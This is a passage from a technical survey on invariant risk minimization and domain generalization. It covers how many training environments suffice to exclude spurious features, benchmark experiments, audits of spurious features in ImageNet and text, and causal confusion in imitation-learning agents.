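Some methods use more of the information in each environment than IRM does. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) avoid IRM's difficult optimization problem. Their basic algorithm computes the average cow photograph in each environment, finds the directions in which these averages differ, discards those directions, and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains. It needs one more environment than the spurious dimension d_s, because the averages from E environments can differ in at most E − 1 independent directions. IRM needs the same number.

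A task with more classes supplies more averages. With k classes, each class contributes up to E − 1 directions, so together they can cover all the spurious dimensions once k(E − 1) reaches d_s. The requirement becomes

$$E\ge\left\lceil \frac{d_s}{k}\right\rceil+1 .$$

For 4,096 spurious dimensions, this means 411 environments with 10 classes and 6 with 1,000. In the cow and camel model, the second class doesn't reduce the number of environments needed, because the camel averages are the cow averages with their signs reversed. For a numerical target, Wang and colleagues again require the full d_s + 1 environments.

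Extra classes reduce the number of environments needed only to the extent that changing the environment shifts different classes differently. Six environments give 5 differences per class, or 5,000 for 1,000 classes, and these must span all 4,096 dimensions. Suppose that moving from one country to another changes the lighting in the same way for every class. All 1,000 classes then show the same five differences, and the algorithm finds 5 spurious directions instead of 4,096. Wang and colleagues assume that the averages of all classes and environments together span as many dimensions as possible, which rules out this case but not every case like it. With four classes, two environments and four spurious dimensions, the class averages can span all four dimensions while every class shifts by the same vector. Two environments are then enough according to the formula, but comparing them reveals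 only one spurious direction.

Wang and colleagues use covariances to reduce the requirement to two environments for any spurious dimension. In the Gaussian model, all spurious features share one noise variance, which may differ between environments, while the variances of the invariant features stay fixed. When the spurious variance does differ, subtracting one environment's covariance matrix from the other's leaves a matrix that contains every spurious direction and no invariant one. The method depends on isotropic noise, because a spurious feature with the same noise variance in both environments would vanish from the difference and be mistaken for an invariant one.

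### Iterative feature matching

An environment with 1,000 spurious features has 1,000 averages for each class but 500,500 distinct entries in its covariance matrix. Chen and colleagues use these covariances in iterative feature matching, and the number of environments their method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features.

1. Split the training environments into separate groups, and start with all the input dimensions.
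2. Using one group, find the largest set of directions along which the inputs with a given label have the same second-moment matrix (the average products of pairs of features) in every environment of the group. Discard the other directions.
3. Repeat on the surviving directions with a fresh group, until only as many remain as there are invariant features. The developer has to know this number.
4. Train a classifier on the remaining directions with ERM.

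Chen and colleagues explain the saving with a rough count. Suppose there are 10 invariant features among 1,010. A method that finds all 10 directions at once has 10 × 1,010 unknowns, and each environment supplies 10 × 10 equations, so it needs more than 101 environments. A method that discards only half of the dimensions has 505 × 1,010 unknowns but gets 505 × 505 equations from each environment, so a few environments are enough. About seven halvings take 1,010 dimensions down to 10. In the formal theorem, the number of rounds grows like log d_s, and the number of environments per round includes further logarithmic factors. Using separate groups of environments matters because a spurious direction that happens to match in one group is not especially likely to match in the next.

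An assumption about randomness pays for this result. In each environment the covariance matrix of the spurious features is

$$\Sigma_e=\bar\Sigma_e+G_eG_e^\top .$$

An adversary may choose the first part, within a size limit, but G_e is a d_s × d_s table of independent random numbers from a standard Gaussian. Every environment therefore gets its own random pattern of correlations among all the spurious features. With 1,000 spurious features, the random part alone gives each feature a variance of about 1,000. Few environments are enough because each one differs from the others in every direction. The low-rank reply, by contrast, needs most spurious directions to be uninformative. Two hospitals that use the same scanner may well produce images whose correlations match in most directions, and the algorithm would keep those directions.

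Chen and colleagues mention that their assumption also permits a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but they describe it as "extremely brittle". They also prove that ERM and IRM can still fail despite the randomness. When there are no more environments than spurious features, there are problems where any linear classifier that exceeds a modest accuracy in every training environment is wrong at least half the time once the spurious averages change sign. If the invariant averages have length 0.1 and the fixed part of the noise has variance 1 for every feature, that threshold is 58%. So under the same model, the number of environments needed can grow linearly with the number of spurious features for IRM and logarithmically for another method, which means premise 1 of the infeasibility argument holds only for particular algorithms.

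### Environments drawn at random

A developer can also set a weaker goal. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* calls environments "domains" and does not distinguish invariant from spurious features. It assumes only that environments are drawn at random from one distribution and that at least one model in the class under consideration has a tolerable error in all of them. The learner has to find a model whose error stays below a threshold τ in most new environments from the same distribution.

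The number of environments this takes depends on the domain shattering dimension. With τ at 30% and a margin α of 10 points, a set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it in two, some model in the class has an error below 20% throughout one part and above 30% throughout the other. The domain shattering dimension D is the size of the largest shattered set. If D is large, a model's success in the environments seen so far is weak evidence that it will succeed in others.

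The learner picks the model whose worst error across the n training environments is lowest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new environments in which this model exceeds the threshold is at most a constant times

$$\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

A lower bound nearly matches this, for a slightly larger family of environments and a somewhat stricter threshold. Ordinary ERM can fail in this setting. For example, if one model has 30% error in every environment and another has no error in half the environments and 50% in the rest, ERM chooses the second because its average error is lower, at 25%.

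The shattering dimension is at most a constant times V·log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension of the model class, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Some families of environments reach this bound. Linear classifiers on a 4,096-dimensional representation have a VC dimension of 4,097, so in the worst case the bound is again linear in the dimension, no better than Theorem 5.1. Fewer environments can be enough when the environments resemble each other. If they fall into a few clusters, and each model's error is similar across the environments in a cluster, the number of clusters limits the shattering dimension, however many features the representation has.

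This guarantee is much weaker than the one Rosenfeld and colleagues study because it permits a model to use proxies. Suppose a proxy works in 999 environments out of 1,000. A random draw of 100 training environments will miss the exception about 90% of the time, and a model that relies on the proxy can satisfy the guarantee if the permitted failure rate is at least one in 1,000. That may be acceptable for the average user of an image classifier. It is less reassuring when an agent has learned a proxy goal, because the exception might be the one situation in which the agent could do serious harm. The guarantee also no longer holds if deployment includes environments that the training distribution never produces.

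Two September 2026 papers by Zheng address how many examples are needed. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* derives a criterion for the number of examples per environment, which falls toward a floor as the number of environments grows. For one illustrative choice of constants and a tolerated excess training error of 0.1, the criterion is 921/E + 50, or about 142 examples in each of 10 environments and 59 in each of 100. The formula comes from an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't establish that smaller samples would fail, and Zheng reports no experiments. It also concerns the average loss. The bound for new environments includes an extra term for how far they differ from the training ones. More training data doesn't reduce this term, which would include the error from a proxy whose relation to the label reversed at deployment. The same kind of term remains in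 the bound for regularized training in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*

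## Experiments that vary the number and diversity of environments

Researchers who build the environments themselves can directly test the theorems' claims about how many are needed. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) does so with three small linear problems. By default, each problem has five invariant features, five spurious ones, and three training environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time, the researchers shuffle the spurious features across examples, so a model that relies on them loses accuracy.

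They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that work on gradients, the directions in which training would move the model's weights. IGA penalizes differences between the environments' gradients. ANDMask changes a weight only if its gradient has the same sign in most environments. They also trained an oracle on data with shuffled spurious features to show the best achievable score.

### Linear unit tests

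The third problem is the Gaussian model of Theorem 5.1 with equal variances. Each environment has its own random averages for the five spurious features, mostly much larger than those of the invariant features. With three environments, the best constant proxy typically separates the two classes about four times as widely as the invariant features do, so the theorem predicts that IRM will use a proxy. IRM's test error was 48–49%, compared with 47–48% for ERM and zero for the oracle. Aubin and colleagues then varied the number of environments from two to ten. IRM came close to the oracle at about six, one more than the number of spurious features. When they kept three environments and added spurious features instead, every method got worse. These experiments directly support premise 1 of the infeasibility argument, though only for five spurious features, not thousands.

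In the first problem, however, IRM lost nothing when the researchers added spurious features. The label there is a number, and the spurious features are effects of it, with noise of variance 1 added. Environments differ only in a variance σ², which sets the scale of both the label's causes and the label's own noise. Consider a predictor f that gives the spurious features a list of weights p. The average of f² is Aσ² + |p|², where the second term comes from the added noise. The average of f times the label is Bσ², and neither A nor B depends on the environment. IRM requires the two averages to be equal, so

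$$(A-B)\,\sigma^2+|p|^2=0\quad\text{in every training environment.}$$

If σ² takes two different values, this can hold only when p is zero. Two environments are therefore enough to exclude any number of spurious features. Theorem 5.1 doesn't cover this case because it concerns environments that shift the averages of the spurious features. The number of environments a developer needs depends on both what changes between them and how many features could mislead the model.

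The second problem imitates cows on grass and camels on sand. All five background features carry the same signal, so they act as a single cue that matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the three environments. The animal's own features are a hundred times weaker. Three environments should be more than enough for one cue, yet IRM's error rates were 43%, 50% and 42%, exactly what a classifier using only the background would get after the shuffle. ERM did slightly better, and the oracle made no errors. Aubin and colleagues point out that a model needs very large weights to classify by the animal alone, and gradient descent has difficulty reaching them. IRM failed here because of optimization, and it still did worse than ERM when given more environments of the same kind.

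### Diversity against sample size

Zhou and colleagues kept the number of environments at four and varied how much they differ. The task was to pick out the 4 invariant features among 20 in synthetic data. The share of correct picks rose from 20% to 100% when they raised the separation parameter γ from 0.1 to 0.6, and from 70% to 100% when they raised the sample size from 200 to 2,000.

They present diversity as the factor that gives the largest gain, but the two comparisons aren't evenly matched. The diversity comparison starts no better than guessing, which would get 20% right, while the other starts at 70% and can gain at most 30 points. Their formula for the critical sample size also divides by γ², so a sixfold increase in separation is equivalent to 36 times as much data, not ten. The experiment agrees with the formula but doesn't show that a developer with a fixed budget should always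 prefer diversity.

More surprisingly, four environments were enough for 16 spurious features, although the full-rank condition requires 17. The task is easier than the one in the theorem because each spurious feature is a separate column of the data, and two environments can reveal that a column's correlation with the label has changed. In a network's representation, spurious directions need not line up with individual units. In the unit tests, when Aubin and colleagues mixed the features of their third problem with a fixed random rotation, ANDMask's performance collapsed because it treats each weight separately, while IRM did as well as before.

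Zhou and colleagues also ran image experiments on ColoredMNIST (the coloured digits), CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, the model has to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities without relying on gender. In Waterbirds, it has to tell land birds from water birds without relying on the background. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as land birds over water, in a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" setting. The last column gives their diagnostic, the median correlation range, computed on the features of an ERM model.

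| Dataset | ERM, low → high | IRM, low → high | Diagnostic, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% | 0.12 → 0.45 |
| CelebA | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% | 0.18 → 0.38 |
| Waterbirds | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% | 0.22 → 0.42 |

Only the ColoredMNIST experiment varies something close to γ, by changing how much the agreement between colour and label differs between environments. In the CelebA and Waterbirds experiments, "low diversity" means that all environments share a spurious correlation of strength 0.9, and "high diversity" means that they share none. This change removes the shortcut from the training data instead of making it vary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't identical to γ, but it leaves out the quantity the theory is about, how the correlations differ between environments. ERM ignores environments, yet it gained 13 points on CelebA and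 16 on Waterbirds from low to high diversity. IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 6 points to 1 and 2, although more informative environments should have widened it.

Even on ColoredMNIST, ERM gained 22 points and IRM 23, so most of the improvement didn't come from comparing environments. IRM also led by 7 points in the low setting, where γ is zero and comparing environments cannot expose colour, so the penalty was probably acting as ordinary regularization there. Sample size also mattered. With 500 examples at γ = 0.4, IRM was 10 points behind a network trained on grey images, but with 2,000 it was only 2 points behind.

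The diagnostic rises with worst-group accuracy within each dataset, but the evidence is three pairs of settings. On ColoredMNIST with γ at zero, it should be about zero but is 0.12. Its values also aren't comparable across datasets. Under IRM, worst-group accuracy was 90% on CelebA, where the diagnostic was 0.38, and 84% on ColoredMNIST, where it was 0.45. A developer also has to compute the diagnostic on the features of an ERM model, because a low value during IRM training can mean either that the environments are too similar or that training has already worked. On ColoredMNIST, the value fell from 0.040 to 0.011 during IRM training while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, because the network was suppressing colour.

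### Planted shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether the origin of a shortcut affects how well IRM removes it. They produced shortcuts in three ways, always with two training environments that differ in the shortcut's strength:

- **Label-generated:** the label determines which token the experimenters insert into the text.
- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influences both the label and the token.
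- **Selection:** the experimenters keep or drop examples so that an existing property of the text lines up with the label. For film descriptions, that property was length.

The test data reverse the shortcut. The table shows test accuracy for ERM and then IRM on three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
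|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM performed best in all nine cases, but its accuracy on data like the training data was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's. When Grunenwald and colleagues varied the gap in shortcut strength between the two environments, a small gap was often enough for IRM to start rejecting the shortcut, and wider gaps tended to help more.

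Two details weaken the result. The researchers chose the penalty weight λ = 100 because it gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on reversed data in 31 of 48 settings. A developer who doesn't know how deployment will differ from training could not choose the weight this way. In the search for this value, ERM scored higher than every version of IRM under confounding, on all three tasks and at every level of label noise. That search averaged over two shortcut strengths, so IRM's advantage under confounding seems to depend on the settings.

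They obtained a more natural shortcut from 397,000 biographies that record each person's profession and gender. They paired professions, such as physician and nurse, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. When the stereotypes were fully reversed at test time, average accuracy over ten pairs was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. ERM did worst when the two professions were similar, because the text then contained few other cues to the profession. IRM got only 47% on attorneys and paralegals, slightly worse than guessing. Gender affects many words in a biography, so this cue is less artificial than an inserted token, but they still needed gender labels to build the environments.

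Each of these experiments varies one shortcut across two environments, which is as many as Theorem 5.1 requires. IRM's success in a 768-dimensional representation supports the low-rank reply that the size of the representation doesn't matter when only one shortcut varies, but it isn't evidence about cases where hundreds vary. The test also reverses only the planted cue, so it doesn't penalize a model for relying on other spurious features in the reviews.

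Results are weaker when researchers don't design the environments around a known shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov that tested IRM on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM had limited benefits when the environments were natural genres of text, and larger ones when the researchers constructed environments that differed in a known bias.

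### The cost of adding environments

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* that adding an environment can do harm, whereas in the theorems about IRM it can only help. Unlike IRM, they require the representation's distribution, given the label, to be the same in every environment. Training maximizes the information that the representation carries about the label, minus a penalty for each pair of environments that the representation distinguishes. Three environments make 3 pairs and 17 make 136, and each added pair can lower the best achievable value of this objective but never raise it. Adding an environment also cannot increase the information about the label carried by the best representation that meets the requirement exactly, if one exists.

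For example, a photograph of a dog shows the texture of its fur, but a sketch does not. If the environments include sketches, the requirement excludes texture, even though texture would help with new photographs. The theorem applies equally to this loss and to the loss of greenness, which is intended. It shows only that the information cannot increase, so experiments have to determine whether the lost part was useful.

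In experiments on digits with varying rotation and colour, Nguyen and colleagues raised the number of environments from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training examples fixed. In the test environment, colour is unrelated to the label, and shape can predict the label only about 75% of the time. They compared CORAL, which matches feature statistics across all environments, with their own method, MESSI, which divides the work among several sub-networks and matches features only within subsets of environments.

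| Training environments | 3 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weakest penalty | 51% | 68% | 72% | 71% | 69% |
| CORAL, strongest penalty | 51% | 60% | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| MESSI | 51% | 74% | 75% | 74% | 73% |

With three environments every method performed at chance, although colour is a single cue. Accuracy rose up to about nine environments and then fell, and it fell furthest under the strongest penalty. Part of the decline may be due to noisier estimates of the statistics that CORAL has to match, because the total number of examples is fixed and each of 17 environments supplies about half as many as each of nine. The early rise is ambiguous too, because colour agrees with the label in some of the available environments and disagrees in others. A larger selection therefore makes colour less useful on average, which would also help ERM, but the tables for this experiment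 contain no ERM scores.

A second experiment includes the missing control, the same architecture trained without any matching. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this control reached 89.1% accuracy. Requiring invariance by matching features across all environments lowered accuracy to 87.1%, while MESSI raised it to 90.9%.

Matching within subsets recovers the lost accuracy by relaxing the constraint that excludes proxies. For example, the stock agency's watermark is invariant within the countries the agency supplies, so a sub-network for those countries may use it. That can raise average accuracy, but a developer who wants to rule out a proxy goal is trying to exclude features that are reliable in only some environments.

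### DomainBed and natural environments

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced DomainBed, a test suite that trains a method on all but one of a dataset's environments and scores it on the one left out. The suite became well known for the paper's finding that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as the specialized methods, including IRM.

Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared methods under the same protocol, averaging scores over four image datasets. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, ERM scored 59.8%, CORAL 58.1% and IRM 52.2%. Among the few newer methods that did better than ERM, Fishr, which regularizes gradients, scored 60.8%, and SAGM, which looks for solutions that small weight changes don't disturb, scored 61.9%. ERM also reached 61.9% with DeiT-S, a pretrained network of a different design, and MESSI reached 66.2% on that network.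 The researchers describe the older scores as reported baselines that provide context, so the comparison doesn't establish how each method would do with equal tuning, but it contains no evidence that IRM has caught up since 2021.

Unlike in the planted experiments, nobody chose the spurious features in DomainBed, and it has few environments. Three of the four datasets leave three for training, and the fourth, DomainNet, leaves five. ResNet-50 represents an image with 2,048 numbers, so by the counting argument IRM should fail to exclude many proxies. But IRM trailed ERM by the least on PACS (2.7 points) and by the most on DomainNet (11 points), so having five training environments instead of three didn't visibly help. The datasets differ in many other ways, and IRM may have failed for reasons unrelated to the number of environments. Its penalty may have been hard to optimize, as in the cows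 and camels problem, or IRM may have discarded features that were useful in the left-out environment.

Photographs from 243 camera traps come closer to meeting the theorems' requirements. They are part of WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, and the task is to identify species at new locations. On a score that weights all species equally, Nguyen and colleagues report 33.2 for MESSI and 26.7 and 28.0 for two related architectures, but no result for IRM. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the WILDS team found no consistent advantage for IRM over ordinary training across the benchmark's datasets. WILDS doesn't identify which features of its photographs are spurious, so we can't tell from its results whether IRM had too few environments or failed to use the ones it had.

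## Counts of spurious features in images, text and agent trajectories

Premise 2 of the infeasibility argument is that a natural dataset contains thousands of spurious features. The camera-trap photographs don't show how many there are. Researchers have searched large datasets for such features, and their totals range from a few hundred to too many to list, mainly because they count different things.

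A potential feature is anything that could correlate with the label in some dataset. For a classifier that recognizes hummingbirds, this could be a bird feeder, a red flower or a photographer's watermark. A present feature correlates with the label in the dataset at hand. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a feeder in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. A used feature changes a trained model's output. Neuhaus and colleagues also found pictures of feeders without birds that all four of the ImageNet classifiers they tried labelled "hummingbird".

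In the worst case, identifying every invariant direction requires environments that expose all potential features, but excluding proxies with IRM usually requires only environments that expose the present features. Premise 4, that a trained model may rely on any proxy that remains, is about used features.

### Single words in text

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Most film reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, but a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone, because it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, each would have a probability of exactly 50% given any one word, and only combinations of words would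 be informative.

Real datasets deviate from this ideal because people choose what goes into them. Gardner and colleagues model the choice as a filter. Somebody draws examples from an unbiased pool, and whenever a given word turns up with a negative label, discards the example with probability r. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share of positive ones is

$$\frac{1}{2-r},$$

which is 52.6% for r = 0.1 and 66.7% for r = 0.5. Collecting more examples from the same people doesn't move this share back towards 50%. It only makes the deviation easier to detect.

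Their test for such deviations compares the share p̂ of a word's n occurrences that come with one label to the share p₀ expected if the word is uninformative:

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so p₀ is one third. With a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, z has to exceed about 5. A word that occurs 100 times passes this threshold if 57% of its occurrences share a label, and a word that occurs 10,000 times passes if 36% do. Gardner and colleagues describe the number of deviations as "very large". The words with the highest z include "for", "to", "there" and "near", which people would be unlikely to list as cues in advance.

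This makes it hard to argue that most directions in text are unrelated to the label, the case in which a few environments exclude every proxy. But the test also depends on the amount of data. Far fewer words passed the threshold in a random 24% of the SNLI training set, so much of the count consists of tiny correlations that are detectable only in a large sample.

To find out whether models use these words, Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words the test had flagged most strongly with the 50 it had flagged least. The model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly flagged words, by 14.7 points for the label "follows", 12.5 for "contradicts" and 7.9 for "neither". On a similar dataset with about a hundredth of the data, the difference was 2.2 points. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural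 and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence. The comparison covers only the two ends of the list, so it doesn't establish how many of the 28,000 words the model uses.

A spurious feature can also be present without affecting a model's predictions. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) trained small networks on synthetic data with two related variables. When the task was simple, the networks' internal features for the two variables depended strongly on each other, but accuracy hardly fell on data where the variables were unrelated.

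### The limits of dataset balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that developers cannot eliminate spurious features by removing every word's correlation with the label. Removing the correlations would otherwise be an alternative to varying them across environments. Their example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorize the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" means positive, it will misclassify "not very good".

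Balancing pairs of words as well would fix this but leave triples unbalanced, and a vocabulary of 28,000 words allows 784 million ordered pairs. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest document would leave nothing to learn from, because the label would no longer depend on the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the signal.

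Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race between datasets and models. HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense questions, excludes examples that were easy for an existing model. The first models tested on it scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. They interpret such gains as larger models finding subtler correlations, although better understanding could produce the same scores.

Their last objection is that some of these correlations are useful. A reader who learns that someone received a gift assumes the person is pleased, and is usually right. Training on data without this correlation would remove a sensible default along with the errors it sometimes causes. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers have good reason to remove.

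Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions the assumption that all correlated words are equally suspect. He regards a word's correlation with the label as a threat when changing the word would leave the label the same. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with a positive label, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

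Jacob Eisenstein's "Informativeness and Invariance" uses a toy grammar that generates restaurant reviews. One parameter, α, ties the dish to the sentiment. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative, though the preference could reverse in another city. Two more parameters control how often reviewers use negation. All the words are uninformative only if α is exactly zero and exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so in real text nearly every word will correlate with the label even if nobody introduced a bias. A significant z-score for a word's correlation with the label is therefore weak evidence that the word is a harmful feature.

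*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks, the more common kind of correlated feature is one the label depends on.

The disagreement is about which changes a developer expects. Suppose reviewers negate or mock the word "amazing" 10% of the time on one website and 40% on another. The word then indicates a positive review 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second, so a model that ignores the word's context will lose accuracy, as Gardner and colleagues fear. The remedy is to read the word in context, because excluding it would discard part of the meaning. On Eisenstein's criterion, invariance learning has to exclude only features like "pizza", which are far fewer than the correlated words. No statistic computed from the dataset alone can distinguish these features from words like "amazing", and he concludes that somebody has to supply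 knowledge of the subject.

### Audits of ImageNet

Images have no words to test one by one, so auditors have started from trained models. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used a network trained to resist small deliberate changes in its input, because the internal units of such a network tend to respond to things people can recognize. For each class, they took the five units that contributed most to the network's prediction of that class. Five crowd workers then looked at the images that activated each unit most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the unit responded to the object itself, another object or the background. A unit counted as spurious for that class if a majority chose another object or the background. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the audit from 232 classes to all 1,000.

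Neuhaus and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a feature harmful only if it can trigger the prediction when the object is absent. For each class, they found the directions in which the network's weighted activations varied most across the training images, then altered a plain grey image to maximize each one. A direction was a candidate if the resulting image did not look like the object but the network still confidently predicted the class, as when an image resembling a bird feeder was classified as a hummingbird. One researcher inspected the ten most promising directions for each class, which took about 13 hours in total, and a second removed doubtful cases.

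| Audit | Classes | Candidates examined per class | Features judged spurious or harmful | Classes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 232 | 5 | 160 of 1,160 | 93 |
| Singla and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 | 630 of 5,000 | 357 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 1,000 | 10 | 322 of 10,000 | 233 |

Both full audits found fewer than one spurious feature per class on average, and most classes had none among the candidates. In 15 classes, however, Singla and colleagues found that all five units were spurious. The totals also count some features more than once. For example, one unit that seems to detect mountains is spurious for ibexes, marmots and skis but essential for valleys and volcanoes.

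Spurious features affect predictions. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the spurious regions of photographs of drakes, a standard network's accuracy fell by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% when they added noise to the bird's own features. Across four standard networks, they found no significant difference between the effects of noise in the two kinds of region. For each of 100 harmful features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs that contained the feature but not the class object. They measured how often a classifier gives a genuine photograph of the class a higher score than one of these. This measure would be 1 for a classifier that ignored the features, and it was between 0.63 and 0.94 for the models they report. Those figures overstate the problem for a typical photograph of a feature such as a feeder, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only images that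 had fooled at least two of four classifiers.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models and found that their biases on individual classes were highly correlated. It attributed this mostly to the data the models shared, and much less to how developers trained them.

For a narrow task, these counts support the low-rank reply. A developer who wants to tell hummingbirds from other birds may have to exclude only one or two features, and a few environments in which those features vary would be enough. For all 1,000 classes together, though, the 322 spurious features outnumber the 243 camera-trap locations that WILDS provides for training, and WILDS has unusually many environments.

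Both audits also give lower bounds on the number of spurious features. The auditors examined only a few candidates per class, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss signals with no location in the image, such as a person's gender. More importantly, they counted the features that models use after ordinary training. A model that can no longer use the feeder may instead use red flowers that were always present, so the number of features to exclude could be larger than the number in use at any one time. Because each audit covers a single dataset, neither can measure the rank of variation.

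A complete list is even less practical for large vision-language models, which train on images and captions from the web. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from a strong model's mistakes instead of annotating every candidate feature in web-scale data. It selects the mistakes that seem due to a spurious correlation and checks them on synthetic images with and without the suspected feature. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses image captions and a language model to automate the search for unexpected associations. Such searches can find features that a model uses, but they can't establish that none remain. Making models larger doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), which tested 194 models from 16 families.

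### Causal confusion in agents

When an agent learns by imitation, its own behavior is a further source of spurious features. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings show the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the brake light is on. This fits the recordings almost perfectly, since the light is on whenever the driver is braking, but on the road the network never starts to brake. The same network trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

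The brake light is a nearly constant proxy because brake lights come on with braking everywhere, so recordings of other drivers in other cities would do little to expose it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies copying the agent's previous action as the widespread form of this problem. An expert's next action usually resembles the last one, so an agent that can infer its last action from past observations may repeat it. *GABRIL* (2025) still calls causal confusion a common problem and tries to reduce it by training agents to attend to what human experts look at.

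More input can therefore make a learner worse. When de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in several control tasks and Atari games, agents needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the agent given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played. They also cite a simulated driving experiment in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that didn't. When it drove, it covered a little over half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions, although results varied a lot between runs.

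With n observed variables, each of which may or may not cause the expert's action, there are 2ⁿ candidate sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues described a Pong screen with 30 numbers, which gives about a billion candidate sets but at most 30 spurious variables. The proofs about environments depend on the number of variables, so the exponential figure doesn't belong in premise 2.

A learner also doesn't have to test the hypotheses one at a time. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then ran it with different subsets and recorded the total reward of each episode. They fitted one weight per variable to estimate which inputs helped. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 14 variables and 16,384 candidate sets, tens of episodes were enough to find the right set.

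The method needs separate variables, which a developer may not have. Performance on a simple task fell when the researchers mixed the variables with a random rotation. The mistake also has to show up in the reward during the episodes that the agent runs. Braking too late shows up quickly, but a proxy goal that differs from the intended one only in rare situations might not.

Learning the reward from human judgments doesn't avoid the problem. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, describes a study in which reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of robot trajectories confused causes with correlates in three tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. Demonstrations by people who were trying to teach made learning more efficient, but none of the ways of collecting preferences prevented the confusion. For a chatbot, spurious features could include an answer's length, its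 formatting and its agreement with the user. If raters tend to prefer longer answers, more comparisons from the same raters will carry the same preference, just as more examples from the same people did in Gardner and colleagues' model.

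## Measurements of how many spurious dimensions a learned representation carries

The ImageNet audits counted features that people can recognize in photographs. The low-rank reply concerns how many directions in a network's activations change their relation to the label from one environment to another. These counts can differ, because hundreds of recognizable features could move together along a few directions, and a network could also spread one feature over many. Researchers have partly measured the number of directions by editing representations, and their figures for a single attribute, gender, range from one to about 300.

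### Rank and participation ratio

A developer can measure the rank of variation by averaging the representation over all examples with one label in each environment, as in the basic algorithm of Wang and colleagues, and counting the independent directions in which the averages differ. With data from five hospitals, the count is at most four, whatever the network has learned.

Sampling noise makes the raw rank uninformative. Averages from finite samples differ slightly in every direction, which pushes the measured rank to its maximum. The participation ratio also takes the sizes of the differences into account. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the environment averages, meaning the variances of those averages along the matrix's principal directions. Then

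$$\text{participation ratio}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Five equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 5. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

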